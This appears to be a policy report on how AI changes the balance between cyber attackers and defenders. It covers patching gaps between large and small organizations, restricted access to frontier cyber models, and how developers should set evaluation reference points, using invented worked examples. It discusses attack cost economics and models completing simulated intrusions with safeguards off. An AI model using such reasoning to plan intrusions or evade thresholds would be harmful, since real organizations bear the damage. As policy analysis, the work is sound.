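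The study has further limits. The company behind it, Alias Robotics, also develops the software that ran the agents. The model is from May 2025. Most of the agents did little, since 12 matches ended in draws and only 3 wins came from an attacker capturing a target file. A fifteen-minute match on a practice machine also leaves out most of what a security operations centre does, such as telling an intruder's activity from that of ordinary staff.

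The most useful result for thresholds is that 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost some availability, though the patch was not always the cause. Organizations delay fixes partly to avoid such failures, so an AI that writes patches quickly will get them installed sooner only if its users trust it not to break things.

Mayoral-Vilches has since cited the contest as evidence that AI defenders "out-patch attackers", but this holds only under the loosest criterion. He also reports a newer demonstration on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, in which attacks that took full control of the undefended robots failed to do so when an AI defender was running. This was a test of his own company's product on two machines, but it illustrates how a defender can stop an attack that the robot alone doesn't.

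### When live defence makes a target harder

Monitoring makes a target harder when the attacker has to take several steps that defenders can see, and the defenders act before the last one. If each of k steps has a chance d of giving the attacker away, and every detection ends the attack, then

chance of success = (1 − d)ᵏ

If an attack takes 10 steps and defenders have a 10% chance of detecting each one, the attacker succeeds about 35% of the time and needs roughly 3 attempts. If AI raises the chance of detection to 20%, the attacker succeeds about 11% of the time and needs roughly 9 attempts, even though every flaw is still there. Limiting access rights helps further because it forces the attacker to take more steps. However, if a model also makes each attempt ten times cheaper, the 9 attempts will cost less than a third of what the 3 did.

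The gain disappears when an attack needs only one step. An attacker who can copy a company's customer files through a single flaw in an internet-facing server finishes before anyone can respond, so CISA's deadline for fixing such flaws helps more than a better alert system. Attackers who stay on routers and other equipment that nobody monitors also face no added difficulty, because d is close to zero there.

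Some targets, such as a browser on a home computer, have no security team watching them, so OpenAI's tests of Astra on a browser and an operating system could reasonably leave out monitoring. A threshold for company networks or power stations has to account for monitoring, because the people watching those systems are part of what makes them hard to attack.

Defenders' speed matters only in relation to the attacker's. Suppose an intruder needs two days to get from an employee's laptop to the company's backups, and the security team takes one day to find and remove intruders, so it stops the attack in time. If a model cuts the intruder's time to two hours, the same team with the same software is too slow. If the team then uses AI to respond within 30 minutes, it is fast enough again. An evaluator who calls a network "monitored" should therefore record how long its defenders take to remove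 an intruder and which parts of the network they can't see.

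## Comparing large and small organizations

Patching and response times differ so much between organizations that an average describes few of them. Many specialists expect AI to widen the differences, because large, well-resourced organizations will use it to harden their systems while small ones fall further behind. If they are right, no single set of targets can represent both groups.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast such a split in May 2025. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it wrote that there would "almost certainly" be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027. The NCSC repeated the judgement in its annual review in November 2025, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses,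 it’s revealed them* (2026) by techUK, the UK technology industry's trade body. The NCSC expects well-resourced organizations to gain most from AI, and those with old technology and little money to become more attractive targets.

The first forecast groups systems, and the second groups organizations by their resources and technology. Neither uses size, which is often related to these differences, but a large organization can depend on very old systems and a small one may have hardly any.

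### How small organizations could fall behind

Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone made the most detailed case for the pessimistic view in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). They worry about "trailing-edge" organizations, which rely heavily on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Improvements in AI could leave these organizations worse off for several reasons.

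One difference between large and small organizations is early access to AI models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that leading US developers first offered their strongest cyber models only to trusted companies and parts of the US government. The aim was to let these partners improve their defences before attackers had similar tools. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without Claude Mythos Preview suggests that access makes a real difference to how many flaws a vendor finds. But the firms with access in his data are all large technology suppliers or banks, so the comparison offers little evidence about small companies that only use software.

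The cost of running the models also matters. Most older security tools need little computing power, whereas the strongest AI models need a great deal, particularly if they run for a long time. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns that defenders may be unable to afford to use these models on everything they own, while an attacker can still afford to use them on one part of it. At $5,000 a search, a county government with 200 internet-connected systems would pay $1 million to search them all, while an attacker would pay $5,000 to search one.

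The burden is heaviest for software that only one organization uses. OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, but everyone who runs Linux can use the resulting fixes. Nobody else has a reason to search a billing program that a contractor wrote for one water company.

A small organization may also have nobody to act on the results. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given any staff cyber security training in the past year. Such firms tend to spend more only after an attack. If attacks rise across the economy, many of these firms will try to hire the same few specialists at once.

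Old software makes the shortage worse. Some energy-sector systems were built before anyone planned to connect them to the internet, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems, which run physical equipment, can be hard to patch or unable to support modern protections. Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that AI struggled more with reworking old code than with writing new code. Models have since become good at finding flaws in old code, including decades-old flaws in Firefox and OpenBSD. Somebody still has to repair them, which is difficult if the original vendor no longer exists.

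A small firm may not be able to check that a fix is safe before installing it. A large company can try the fix on a copy of its system first, but a clinic with a single booking server has to install it on that server, and if the fix breaks something, the clinic can't take bookings. *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Chainguard in which 59% of the smaller companies named difficulty testing patches as a barrier.

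### Whether attackers will still ignore them

Many trailing-edge organizations have escaped serious attacks because they weren't worth an attacker's time. In its simplest form, an attack pays if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from it, and c is the cost of the attempt. Before AI, c was mostly skilled labour, which was scarce. Murphy and Stone argue that AI lowers it by doing the labour itself and lets less skilled people take part. They also expect it to hide clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as reused code and working hours, so fewer people will fear arrest.

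*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives figures that show how far the cost of an attack might fall. In March 2026, the NCSC estimated that one full attempt on a simulated company network with a leading public model cost about £65. No public model completed that attack, but in July the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, completed an attack on another simulated company network in six or seven out of ten attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the second attack.

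Suppose an expert's time is worth £50 an hour, so 20 hours of work costs £1,000. If attacking a small firm has a 10% chance of earning a £5,000 ransom, the expected return is £500. An attacker who relied on the expert would lose money, but one who paid £65 for a model would profit. Finding the target and collecting the money would add to the cost, but the attack would still be profitable at a total of £200.

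By this argument, a small firm with the same software and habits as last year can become a worthwhile target just because attackers' costs fell.

### What UK surveys show

The UK government surveys businesses' security habits every year. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records a decline among small businesses:

| Small businesses that had | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
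|---|---|---|
| Carried out a cyber security risk assessment | 48% | 41% |
| A formal policy covering cyber security risks | 59% | 52% |
| A business continuity plan that covers cyber security | 53% | 44% |

The fall returned small businesses to their 2023/24 level, so it may only reverse one good year. Among micro businesses, the survey's smallest category, the share with an outside security provider rose from 39% to 44%. Larger firms were better prepared on paper, with 57% of medium businesses and about 70% of large ones having a formal cyber security strategy.

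These survey results cannot show the effect of the 2026 models. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* (2026), DSIT conducted the interviews between August and December 2025, before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026. The results do show that many small firms were poorly prepared when those models arrived.

Large firms were nonetheless more likely to report a breach or attack. *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that 69% of large businesses, 65% of medium, 46% of small and 42% of micro had experienced one in the previous year. Most of these incidents were phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. A company with 5,000 employees receives more such messages than one with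 5 and has more people looking out for them, so the figures can't show that small firms are harder to break into.

The survey results suggest that a wave of attacks had not yet arrived. Ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, affected 1% of businesses, down from 3% the year before. If AI had made small firms much more profitable to attack by late 2025, that share should have risen. But a percentage this small can easily change by chance, and the next edition of the survey will be a better test.

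### Hardening that small firms inherit

Many small firms run very little software themselves, whereas the pessimistic case assumes that an organization runs its own. A 20-person accountancy practice might rent its email, file storage and bookkeeping as online services. The vendor runs these on its own servers, so it can install a fix once and protect every customer immediately. The practice doesn't need to know about the flaw or test the fix.

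Murphy and Stone accept this point, writing that cloud services, where the vendor can apply patches automatically, get fixes "categorically faster" than software on a customer's own premises. They advise trailing-edge organizations to choose vendors with good security records, because a well-maintained service can replace a vulnerable system the customer would otherwise maintain. The 43-day median in Verizon's data shows how slowly organizations often do this maintenance themselves.

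The surge in flaw discoveries therefore makes firms that rent their software as a service safer, but creates more work for firms that run their own. When a vendor repairs a flaw in a service it runs, customers get the fix automatically and attackers have no unpatched copies to exploit. If customers install the product themselves, each must apply the fix, and attackers can study the patch. A vendor that doubles the number of flaws it repairs doubles the patching work for these customers, at a time when models can turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

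Automatic updates give a similar benefit for programs on people's own machines. A sole trader whose laptop updates Firefox automatically gets the same fixes as a bank, and may get them sooner if the bank tests each update before installing it.

Small firms can also share defenders by hiring a security provider. Few can afford a team to watch their network around the clock, but a provider can watch hundreds of networks, and AI can reduce the number of people it needs for each. techUK notes that AI could bring advanced protection to organizations that previously couldn't pay for it.

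Inherited hardening has limits, though, because a vendor can repair its own program but can't stop a customer's employee from giving a password to a criminal. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's latest review began through a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a genuine account, or a remote-access service. Renting software from a good vendor helps mainly with the first of these. Murphy and Stone also point out that companies hosting services on Google's infrastructure often have enough software of their own to need their own security spending.

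A vendor's neglect also leaves its customers vulnerable. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt their communications. The fix was simple, and web servers and browsers got it quickly. But makers of industrial controllers and network equipment had built OpenSSL into their products, and each had to produce and test its own update. That took weeks, and customers whose supplier had gone out of business never got an update.

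### Old systems in large companies

Large companies have more staff and money, but they accumulate old systems through decades of growth and mergers. One forgotten system led to a major breach at Equifax, a US credit reporting agency. In March 2017, Apache announced a serious flaw in Struts, an open-source tool that Equifax used to build web applications. A government department alerted the company, which began patching at once and thought it had finished within days. It had missed one application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans over the 76 days before they were noticed.

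Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. One audit had found eight weaknesses in its patch management and recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its systems, but the company had not carried out the recommendations by the time of the attack. Murphy and Stone therefore count it as a trailing-edge organization despite its size. They think AI could have helped by listing machines from network traffic, so that the company did not have to rely on employees to remember them.

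Chainguard's survey suggests that Equifax was not unusual. Poireault reports that 66% of security leaders at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more said their company left high- or critical-severity flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with revenue below $250 million.

Chainguard, which sells secure software components, commissioned the survey, and Wakefield Research questioned 1,300 security leaders online in September 2026. Chainguard has an interest in making patching look like a serious problem, so the overall percentages deserve some suspicion. Its reason to invent a gap between large and small companies is less obvious.

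The more serious problem is that companies can only report unpatched flaws they know about. A large company with scanning tools and a full inventory has a long list of them, while a smaller one that never scans its network can honestly answer that it leaves nothing unpatched. Part of the gap could therefore come from large companies knowing more about their own weaknesses.

Size alone could also produce a gap of this kind. If every company had a 1% chance of leaving any given serious flaw unpatched, then the chance of leaving at least one would be

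1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of serious flaws the company has to deal with. That comes to about 27% for a company with 31 flaws and 66% for one with 108, so two equally careful companies could match Chainguard's figures exactly. This is a simplification, since "at least sometimes" presumably means more than once. But for an attacker who needs only one way in, the larger company would still be more exposed on this measure.

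Chainguard's survey also did not cover small firms, since respondents' companies had at least 500 employees, or 250 in Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. British official statistics class any business with 250 or more employees as large, so the survey compares large companies with very large ones. According to NCSC's *Motivating small organisations to take action*, the UK has about 5.5 million organizations with fewer than 50 employees, which make up more than 99% of its businesses and provide 48% of its jobs.

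The survey is more useful on why companies leave flaws unpatched. The largest companies mainly blamed business decisions, with 48% saying that patching was too disruptive and 46% that work that brings in revenue took priority. Smaller companies mainly lacked capacity, for example to test patches. AI could ease that problem if models become reliable at testing patches, but better models won't make a factory manager more willing to stop the production line. The largest companies may therefore not patch faster, even though they have better tools.

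### Countries cut off from the strongest models

An organization's location can matter as much as its budget. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

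By October, Anthropic was again opening its strongest models to more security teams, but the episode showed that a government can remove a defensive tool within days. The UK's Project DROMOS uses frontier AI to search government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential flaws, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A programme like that would have to stop or change models if a foreign government withdrew the one it relied on.

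Most countries can't replace such a model with their own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of building the most advanced models grows two to three and a half times each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them. They recommend several partial remedies, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing, and models that anyone can download and run.

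These downloadable models, known as open-weight models, are a weaker substitute. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the strongest open-weight model on the test of V8 browser flaws that OpenAI later found too easy for Astra. But it didn't get the browser engine to run code of its choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of them. It finished the 32-step simulated network once in ten attempts. A defender restricted to Kimi K3 would miss many flaws that an attacker with a stronger model could exploit. Criminals can download it too, and the testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

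Losing access matters less to a country than these figures might suggest. Its hospitals and businesses may still use software from American vendors that search their products for vulnerabilities with the strongest models, and they receive the fixes like any other customer. Woodward and Rogoyski also think the danger is mainly in the future, because most intruders still get in through basic security failures. The main exception is the country's own software. No foreign vendor will search a tax or health records system that only the country's government uses.

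### Schemes to widen access

Developers have been widening access since the first restricted releases. Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June and later merged it into a wider programme. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, announced before Glasswing, has grown to thousands of individuals and organizations, according to CyberScoop.

OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized cyber models for more sensitive work, such as authorized test attacks. By September 2026, OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organizations and workspaces. It then committed $1 billion in subsidized access, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority,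 starting in the United States. OpenAI is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among thousands of US public-sector organizations, to train and support some of them.

Access helps only if someone has time to use it, and Chainguard's survey suggests that many organizations lack that time. Although 70% of respondents found it easy to get a budget for defences against AI threats, 39% had bought tools they had not yet deployed, and only 22% rated their tools very effective. All the companies surveyed had at least hundreds of employees. A town's water department with one IT worker would probably have more trouble using a model, even if it were free.

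Partners can do part of that work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which security vendors and consultancies such as CrowdStrike, Sophos and Accenture use the models in the products and services they sell. The partner keeps control of the model, reviews its findings and agrees the limits of the work with the customer. Customers therefore don't need OpenAI's approval or their own specialists, but they do need a provider. In the UK, 44% of micro businesses had one in 2025, so this route would miss more than half of them, and existing providers may not offer the new tools.

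Governments also offer small firms some help. The UK announced a £2.4 million fund in November 2026 that gives them 75% off a first Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections. The fund comes to about 44 pence for each of the country's 5.5 million small organizations, so it can reach only a small fraction of them. CSIS recommends that the US Congress pay for work by small and medium-sized businesses, local utilities and open-source projects.

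Support for open-source maintainers may help small organizations the most per dollar, because one repair can reach everyone who uses the software. OpenAI cites an estimate that open source makes up 70–90% of modern software. But maintainers were already overloaded with reports in the spring. A scheme that gives them another model for finding flaws could lengthen their backlog unless it also pays for people to check and release the fixes. Even then, many small users won't benefit until other vendors add the fixes to their products, as with Heartbleed.

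### Which dividing lines the evidence supports

The best-supported way to divide organizations is by whether they rely on old systems they must maintain themselves. This explains what happened at Equifax and at Britain's National Health Service, both of which would count as safe if judged by size. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware severely disrupted the health service for a day, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier. Reliance on old systems also explains why a small firm that rents its software can be better patched than a company with a thousand times its revenue.

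Size matters mostly among organizations that run their own systems, where a larger staff can test fixes, respond to intruders and keep an inventory, as Equifax should have done. It matters less among firms that rent nearly everything, since the vendor largely handles those tasks. The surveys support this only indirectly, because they measure firms' self-reported habits, not how long an attacker would need to break in.

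Access to the strongest models makes a clear difference to organizations that write or maintain their own software, including vendors and some banks and government departments, because it helps them find flaws they would otherwise miss. Direct access does little by itself for other organizations, whose safety depends more on whether their suppliers have searched their products for flaws and whether the fixes have been installed.

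Sector is a rough guide to the other differences. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, where security tends to be less mature. Energy companies face much stricter rules, but many depend on old equipment that is hard to patch. ICAEW describes education as particularly vulnerable. A sector's exposure can therefore reflect weak regulation in one case and old equipment in another, and organizations within the same sector can still differ widely.

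Small utilities are the clearest concern because several of these disadvantages apply to them at once. A local water company may have old control equipment, a single IT worker and no approved access to a strong model. A successful attack on it would affect people who have no other water supply. An accountancy practice of the same size may have no control equipment at all. A survey could test these distinctions by asking each organization who installs its updates, how old its oldest internet-connected system is, and whether anyone has searched its code with a recent model.

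## Choosing the reference point, with a worked example

When organizations improve their defenses at different speeds, the choice of reference point can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A developer has five main options: targets as they were on a fixed date; targets as they are today; a named list of products and controls; separate levels for strong, average and weak targets; or a comparison of how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw and how quickly defenders can patch it.

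A reference date can apply to the attacker's tools as well as to the targets, and most writing on AI risk baselines is about the tools. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists other possible baselines, including human performance and the company's own previous model.

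A baseline that moves with the newest models can hide a series of small increases in danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. Using targets from a later date can also make a verdict milder, but this may be justified because some defenders have improved.

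### Five reference points

#### A fixed date

A fixed-date reference measures how far models have improved against targets that never change, so a series of small improvements appears as one large improvement. However, it also produces a growing number of outdated alarms.

The Frontier Model Forum also sees a commercial problem. A company that holds itself to an old standard may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to maintain that standard if the rest of the industry has not adopted it.

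Almost any evaluator with access to the model could check a fixed-date result, because old versions of open-source software stay available for years. A fixed date suits products better than company networks, because a tester can reinstall a server from 2025 but can't recreate the security team that was watching it.

#### Today's targets

A rolling reference measures how dangerous a model is against current defences, which is usually what a developer wants to know at release. But it makes results hard to compare over time. If one model breaks into 12 of 20 current targets in March and its successor breaks into 9 of 20 in September, the successor may be weaker or the targets may be harder, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

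Outsiders can check the result for a product if the developer records the exact version and settings, but they can't easily check a claim about "today's hospitals" because nobody publishes how long it takes to break into one. OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. Such an institution could keep a dated sample of ordinary systems that no developer had picked.

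#### A named list of products and controls

A list might specify the latest stable version of Chrome on Windows 11 and a 50-machine network that uses MFA, installs fixes within 14 days and has security staff on call at night. Tests based on the list cover exactly those systems. An auditor can check it more easily than any other kind of reference point, because nobody has to interpret the word "hardened".

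The weakness is that the verdict may not hold for targets that aren't on the list. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges in a test called FrontierCyber. It could not defeat the fully hardened targets and solved none of the 15 hardest cases. OpenAI still rated the model Critical. If the threshold had named only FrontierCyber's fully hardened targets, the model would have stayed below it, but if the threshold had named the Linux kernel on an ordinary desktop, the model would have crossed it hundreds of times over.

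The wording of a list also determines how it ages. "The latest version of Chrome" is a rolling reference, and "Chrome 140" is a fixed-date one. Vendors and developers may also give the listed products extra attention, which would make them less typical of other products over time.

#### Separate levels

With separate levels, a developer sets different thresholds for strong, middling and weak targets. This measures who is exposed, which a single verdict can't do. GPT-6 Cyber's scores on a test called ExploitGym show why the split is useful. According to Atom Heart Magazine, it scored about 48% on the ordinary version, compared with about 42% for GPT-6 Astra, and about 37% on a hardened version, compared with about 30% for Astra. Its advantage was therefore at least as large on the harder targets, which a pooled score would have hidden.

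Any evaluator with the model could repeat such a test. Confirming that a "weak" test target resembles a real clinic or water company is much harder. Insurers, sector regulators and firms that investigate break-ins probably know most about that, and a developer would need their help. The boundaries between types of target are also blurry. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* sorts targets into national government, critical infrastructure, large organizations, and small and medium ones, but a single organization can belong partly to several of its categories.

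#### A race between exploit and patch

A race measures whether an attacker with the model can build a working exploit before defenders fix the flaw. It is the only one of the five that includes the defenders' speed. It doesn't cover attacks that need no software flaw, such as those that start with a stolen password.

A yes-or-no result can also hide a large change. In the earlier case, where the model needs 5 days and the vendor needs 20, the attacker has 15 days to use the exploit. If both become five times as fast, the attacker still finishes first but has only 3 days. It is therefore better to record the length of the gap than to record who finishes first.

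An evaluator can measure how long an exploit takes to develop, and patch release dates are public. But companies that scan their customers' machines hold most of the data on when patches are installed, so an outsider would have to rely on them to measure the step that matters most to trailing-edge organizations.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The example measures hardness in skilled hours, meaning hours of work by a competent attacker.

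At the start, breaking into a strong organization takes 2,000 hours of skilled work, a middling one 200 and a weak one 20. Strong organizations make up 5% of the total, middling ones 45% and weak ones 50%. Defensive AI then multiplies the hours by 4 for strong organizations and by 1.5 for middling ones, but leaves them unchanged for weak ones. Finally, a new model cuts the attacker's hours to a tenth against all three groups.

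| Group | Share of organizations | Hours at the start | Defence multiplier | Hours after both changes | How much easier to attack than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 2,000 | 4 | 800 | 2.5 times |
| Middling | 45% | 200 | 1.5 | 30 | 6.7 times |
| Weak | 50% | 20 | 1 | 2 | 10 times |

The developer's threshold is "an attacker with 500 hours can break into a strong target". It doesn't give a date.

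With a fixed-date reference, the evaluator tests the model on strong targets as they were at the start. The attack takes 2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 hours, which is less than 500 hours, so the model crosses the threshold. With a rolling reference, the evaluator tests it on strong targets as they are now. The attack takes 2,000 × 4 ÷ 10 = 800 hours, which is more than 500 hours, so the model doesn't cross the threshold.

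Both evaluators have done their work correctly. But under the rolling reading, the developer could release the model without the safeguards even though all three groups are easier to attack than at the start.

The "times easier" figures don't show how many organizations an attacker can now reach. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the worked example, 2,000 hours of work used to be enough to break into 1 strong organization, 10 middling ones or 100 weak ones. Afterwards it is enough for 2 or 3 strong ones, 67 middling ones or 1,000 weak ones.

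Irregular, a company that tests models' attack abilities, worries about the rise from 100 to 1,000. Its *Offense at Scale* argues that most defences rely on "attacker scarcity", which protects small firms until attacks become cheap. Irregular benefits from demand for testing, but its argument requires only the arithmetic above and an attacker who wants many small gains.

### The rules behind the example

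Let H be the hours an attack took at the start, D the defence multiplier and A the attack multiplier, meaning the factor by which the model cuts the attacker's hours. Then

hours now = H × D ÷ A

A group is safer than at the start only if D is greater than A. For the strong group, D is 4 and A is 10, so it is less safe than at the start despite much better defences. This rule doesn't depend on the threshold or on how many hours the attack originally took.

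If T is the number of hours in the threshold, the readings give different conditions for crossing it:

- On the fixed-date reading, a model crosses the threshold when A is at least H ÷ T. Here that is 2,000 ÷ 500 = 4.
- On the rolling reading, a model crosses it when A is at least D × H ÷ T. Here that is 4 × 4 = 16.

The two readings therefore give different results only for models whose attack multiplier is between 4 and 16, like the one in the example.

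For a model with an attack multiplier of 10, the same conditions imply that the readings begin to disagree once the strong group's defence multiplier passes T × A ÷ H = 500 × 10 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5. If that multiplier starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 2.5 after about 1.32 years, or 16 months (2^1.32 ≈ 2.5).

| Months since the fixed date | Strong group's defence multiplier | Hours on the rolling reading | Rolling verdict | Strong group compared with the start |
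|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | Crossed | 10 times easier to attack |
| 12 | 2 | 400 | Crossed | 5 times easier |
| 16 | 2.5 | 500 | On the line | 4 times easier |
| 24 | 4 | 800 | Not crossed | 2.5 times easier |
| 40 | 10 | 2,000 | Not crossed | As hard as at the start |

The fixed-date reading stays at 200 hours throughout. From month 16 to month 40, the rolling verdict is "not crossed" even though strong organizations are still easier to attack than they were before the model existed. This period lasts two years because the developer set the threshold at a quarter of the original 2,000 hours, and a multiplier that doubles every year takes two years to grow fourfold. A threshold closer to 2,000 hours would shorten the period.

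The table also assumes that attackers keep the same model for more than three years. If the attack multiplier also doubles every year, the strong group never catches up, and the rolling reading stays at 200 hours.

### How far to trust the hours

The conclusions depend on two kinds of number, and estimates of how many hours an attack takes are the less reliable kind. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* mentions earlier work in which cost estimates for offensive operations differed by a factor of a million. Much smaller errors could change the verdicts in the example. If strong targets took 6,000 hours at the start instead of 2,000, the fixed-date reading would be 600 hours, and the model would not cross the threshold on either reading. If they took 1,000, the rolling reading would be 400, and the model would cross it on both. The readings disagree only when the original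 figure is between 1,250 and 5,000 hours.

The multipliers are easier to measure than total hours. An evaluator can have similar specialists attack the same target with and without the model, then divide one time by the other. Anyone who overestimates hours will probably do so in both cases, so the errors largely cancel. To measure the defence multiplier, the evaluator needs to have the same attackers use the same tools against the old and new versions of a target. A developer with a limited budget would learn more from these ratios than from a single estimate of total hours.

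The attack multiplier is still easy to exaggerate, because a model may speed up only part of the work. If it speeds up a share s of the hours by a factor of k, then

A = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Suppose that finding a flaw and building the exploit takes 80% of the hours, and the model does that part 100 times faster. The overall multiplier is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even if the model did that part instantly, the multiplier would be only 5, because the other 20% takes as long as before. The example's tenfold cut requires a model that speeds up at least 90% of the work.

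But 4.8 is enough to cross the fixed-date threshold. The attack takes about 416 hours, 400 of them spent on steps that people carry out at the old speed. The model would fail a test that required it to complete the whole attack alone. Irregular similarly argues that evaluations focused on autonomy miss progress on the steps that used to require a specialist. Counting an attacker's remaining hours captures that progress.

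### If the strong group improves much more

Now suppose that defensive AI multiplies the strong group's hours by 20 and nothing else changes. Breaking into a strong organization then takes 2,000 × 20 ÷ 10 = 4,000 hours, twice as many as at the start. The strong group is safer because 20 is greater than 10.

The fixed-date reading is still 200 hours, so the model still crosses the threshold. This correctly warns that attacks have become easier against 95% of organizations, whose hours have fallen from 200 to 30 or from 20 to 2, but the warning is wrong for the strong 5%. The rolling reading is 4,000 hours, far above the 500-hour threshold, so it does not show that anyone is worse off.

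The fixed-date alarm is correct for the 95% partly by luck. The threshold mentions only strong targets, and the evaluator tested nothing else. The alarm also reflects the danger to weaker organizations because they have improved so little that attackers' abilities have increased about as much against them as against the old strong targets. If weaker organizations had also become 20 times harder to attack, the same alarm would have sounded and been wrong for them too.

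An average across all organizations would be worse than either reading. At the start, the average is 200 hours (5% of 2,000, plus 45% of 200, plus 50% of 20). Afterwards it is 214.5 hours (5% of 4,000, plus 45% of 30, plus 50% of 2). The average rises slightly, as if organizations had become harder to attack, even though 19 out of 20 have become much easier to attack.

Counting organizations equally treats them as equally important, though a large bank holds more money than a thousand accountancy practices. But weighting them by expected damage would change the answer only if the strong group accounted for nearly all of it. If we assume, as a rough simplification, that expected damage doubles when an attack takes half as long, then damage to the strong group halves, while damage to the middling group rises 6.7-fold and damage to the weak group 10-fold. Total damage would fall only if strong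 organizations accounted for at least 92% of it at the start.

A multiplier of 20 is also optimistic, because new models were still finding many serious flaws in Firefox and the Linux kernel in the autumn of 2026. Irregular thinks that defenders who keep making structural improvements, such as limiting what one break-in can reach, could eventually gain the advantage, because each layer of defense reduces what an attacker gains from further effort. If that happens, organizations with the staff to make such changes will probably gain the advantage first, as in this version of the example.

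### Why report both readings

If a developer publishes both figures, readers can calculate the defence multiplier. In the first version of the example, the rolling reading is 800 hours and the fixed-date reading is 200, so strong targets have become 800 ÷ 200 = 4 times harder for the same attacker. That is less than the attack multiplier of 10, so defenders have not caught up. With only the 800-hour figure, readers could not tell whether the targets were well defended or the model was weak.

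Each combination of verdicts also points to a different situation:

| Fixed-date reading | Rolling reading | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Not crossed | Not crossed | The model doesn't help enough to endanger strong targets |
| Crossed | Not crossed | The model is a powerful attack tool, strong targets have hardened, and weaker ones may not have |
| Crossed | Crossed | Strong targets are exposed now |
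| Not crossed | Crossed | Strong targets have become easier to attack since the fixed date, for reasons other than this model |

The last combination could occur if a vendor cut its search for flaws while adding a lot of new code. If the strong group's multiplier fell to 0.7, a model with an attack multiplier of only 3 would need 2,000 × 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 467 hours. It would cross the threshold on the rolling reading but not on the fixed-date reading, which gives 667 hours.

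Some developers have already used both kinds of baseline for the attacker's tools. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to measure how dangerous a model was before safeguards. When deciding which safeguards to require, Anthropic could consider whether a competitor had released a similar model without equivalent protections. OpenAI's framework also let the company loosen its requirements if a competitor had released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

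In both cases, changes in the outside world could affect the response without changing the measurement of the model. The same division would work for targets: the fixed-date reading would decide whether a model counts as a powerful attack tool, and the rolling reading would help decide who can have it and with what safeguards. A developer should settle in advance which results lead to which safeguards, because if it decides after seeing both numbers, it can pick the more convenient one.

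### Why set separate levels

Reporting both readings still leaves out the middling and weak groups, because both concern strong targets. In the example, a developer could set a level for each group at a quarter of its original hours:

| Group | Level | Hours now | Crossed on the rolling reading | Attack multiplier at which a model would cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 800 | No | 16 |
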